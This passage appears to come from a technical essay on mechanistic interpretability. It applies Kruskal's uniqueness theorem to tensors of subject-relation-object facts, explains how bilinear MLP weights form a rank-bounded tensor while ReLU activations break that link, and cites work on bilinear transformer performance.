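*Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz, 2026) proves that a tensor that meets this condition also has border rank r. Tensors of lower rank therefore cannot come arbitrarily close to it, which removes one of the problems with noise. The known algorithms based on the condition can still be slow.

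The eight facts don't meet the condition. The five outer products that add up to their tensor have Kruskal ranks of 5 for the subjects, 1 for the relations and 2 for the objects. These ranks add up to 8, but the theorem requires 12. The factors are not unique, because two of the outer products have the same relation vector, "born in" plus "lives in". Together they form an ordinary matrix of rank 2, which can be split into two outer products in infinitely many ways.

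This is a general problem for sets of facts. If two components have the same relation vector, the Kruskal rank for relations is 1. The other two Kruskal ranks are each at most r, so the three add up to at most 2r + 1 and the condition always fails. The theorem therefore cannot identify the factors of a tensor in which each relation has its own group of components. The condition can hold only if relations combine shared components in different proportions, as the tensor account proposes.

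Even if the tensor has a unique decomposition, that does not show that the model computes with its factors or that they mean anything to a person.

### Bilinear MLPs as tensors

One type of MLP has a tensor built into its weights. A bilinear MLP is a gated MLP without the curve, so each neuron simply multiplies the dot products of x with its two detecting vectors, kᵢ and gᵢ:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ (kᵢ·x)(gᵢ·x) vᵢ

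For example, a neuron with detecting vectors (1, −1) and (1, 1) and writing vector (0, 1) turns x = (2, 1) into 1 × 3 × (0, 1) = (0, 3).

A layer's weights form a third-order tensor, the sum of kᵢ ⊗ gᵢ ⊗ vᵢ over its neurons. Each neuron contributes one outer product, so the tensor of a layer with m neurons has rank at most m. The rank can be lower if some neurons duplicate or cancel parts of others.

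This tensor is indexed by coordinates, but it is connected to the logit tensor, which is indexed by subjects, relations and objects. If x is the sum of a subject's vector s and a relation's vector q, each neuron's product contains the mixed terms (kᵢ·s)(gᵢ·q) and (kᵢ·q)(gᵢ·s), along with terms that depend on only s or only q. Each mixed term contributes one outer product to the logit tensor. In a one-layer model with m neurons and no rescaling, the part of the logit tensor that depends jointly on the subject and relation therefore has rank at most 2m.

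Ordinary activation functions break this link. Suppose three subjects have the values 1, 2 and 3 along a ReLU neuron's detecting vector, and three relations have the values 0, −1 and −2. The neuron's activation is ReLU of the sum:

| | Relation 1 | Relation 2 | Relation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Subject 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

This matrix has rank 3, although it comes from a single neuron. With 100 subjects and 100 relations arranged the same way, the rank would be 100. No fixed tensor can reproduce the neuron, even one with more indices, because a tensor applied to copies of x gives a polynomial, and a polynomial that is zero for every negative input is zero everywhere.

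The bilinear form could still be practical. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) report in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* that it performs competitively, and that they found interpretable low-rank structure in the weights of models trained on toy tasks, images and text. A blog post, *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, reports that bilinear MLPs did about as well as gated ones in language models with about 500 million parameters. When softmax attention was also replaced with a polynomial version, the model needed about 4% more training data to reach the same loss, although the change hurt smaller models much more.

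These models would be good for testing the tensor account, because their weights alone set an upper limit on the rank of each MLP layer's tensor. Llama, Qwen and Gemma keep the nonlinear activation function, so the number of neurons in their MLPs doesn't limit the rank in this way.
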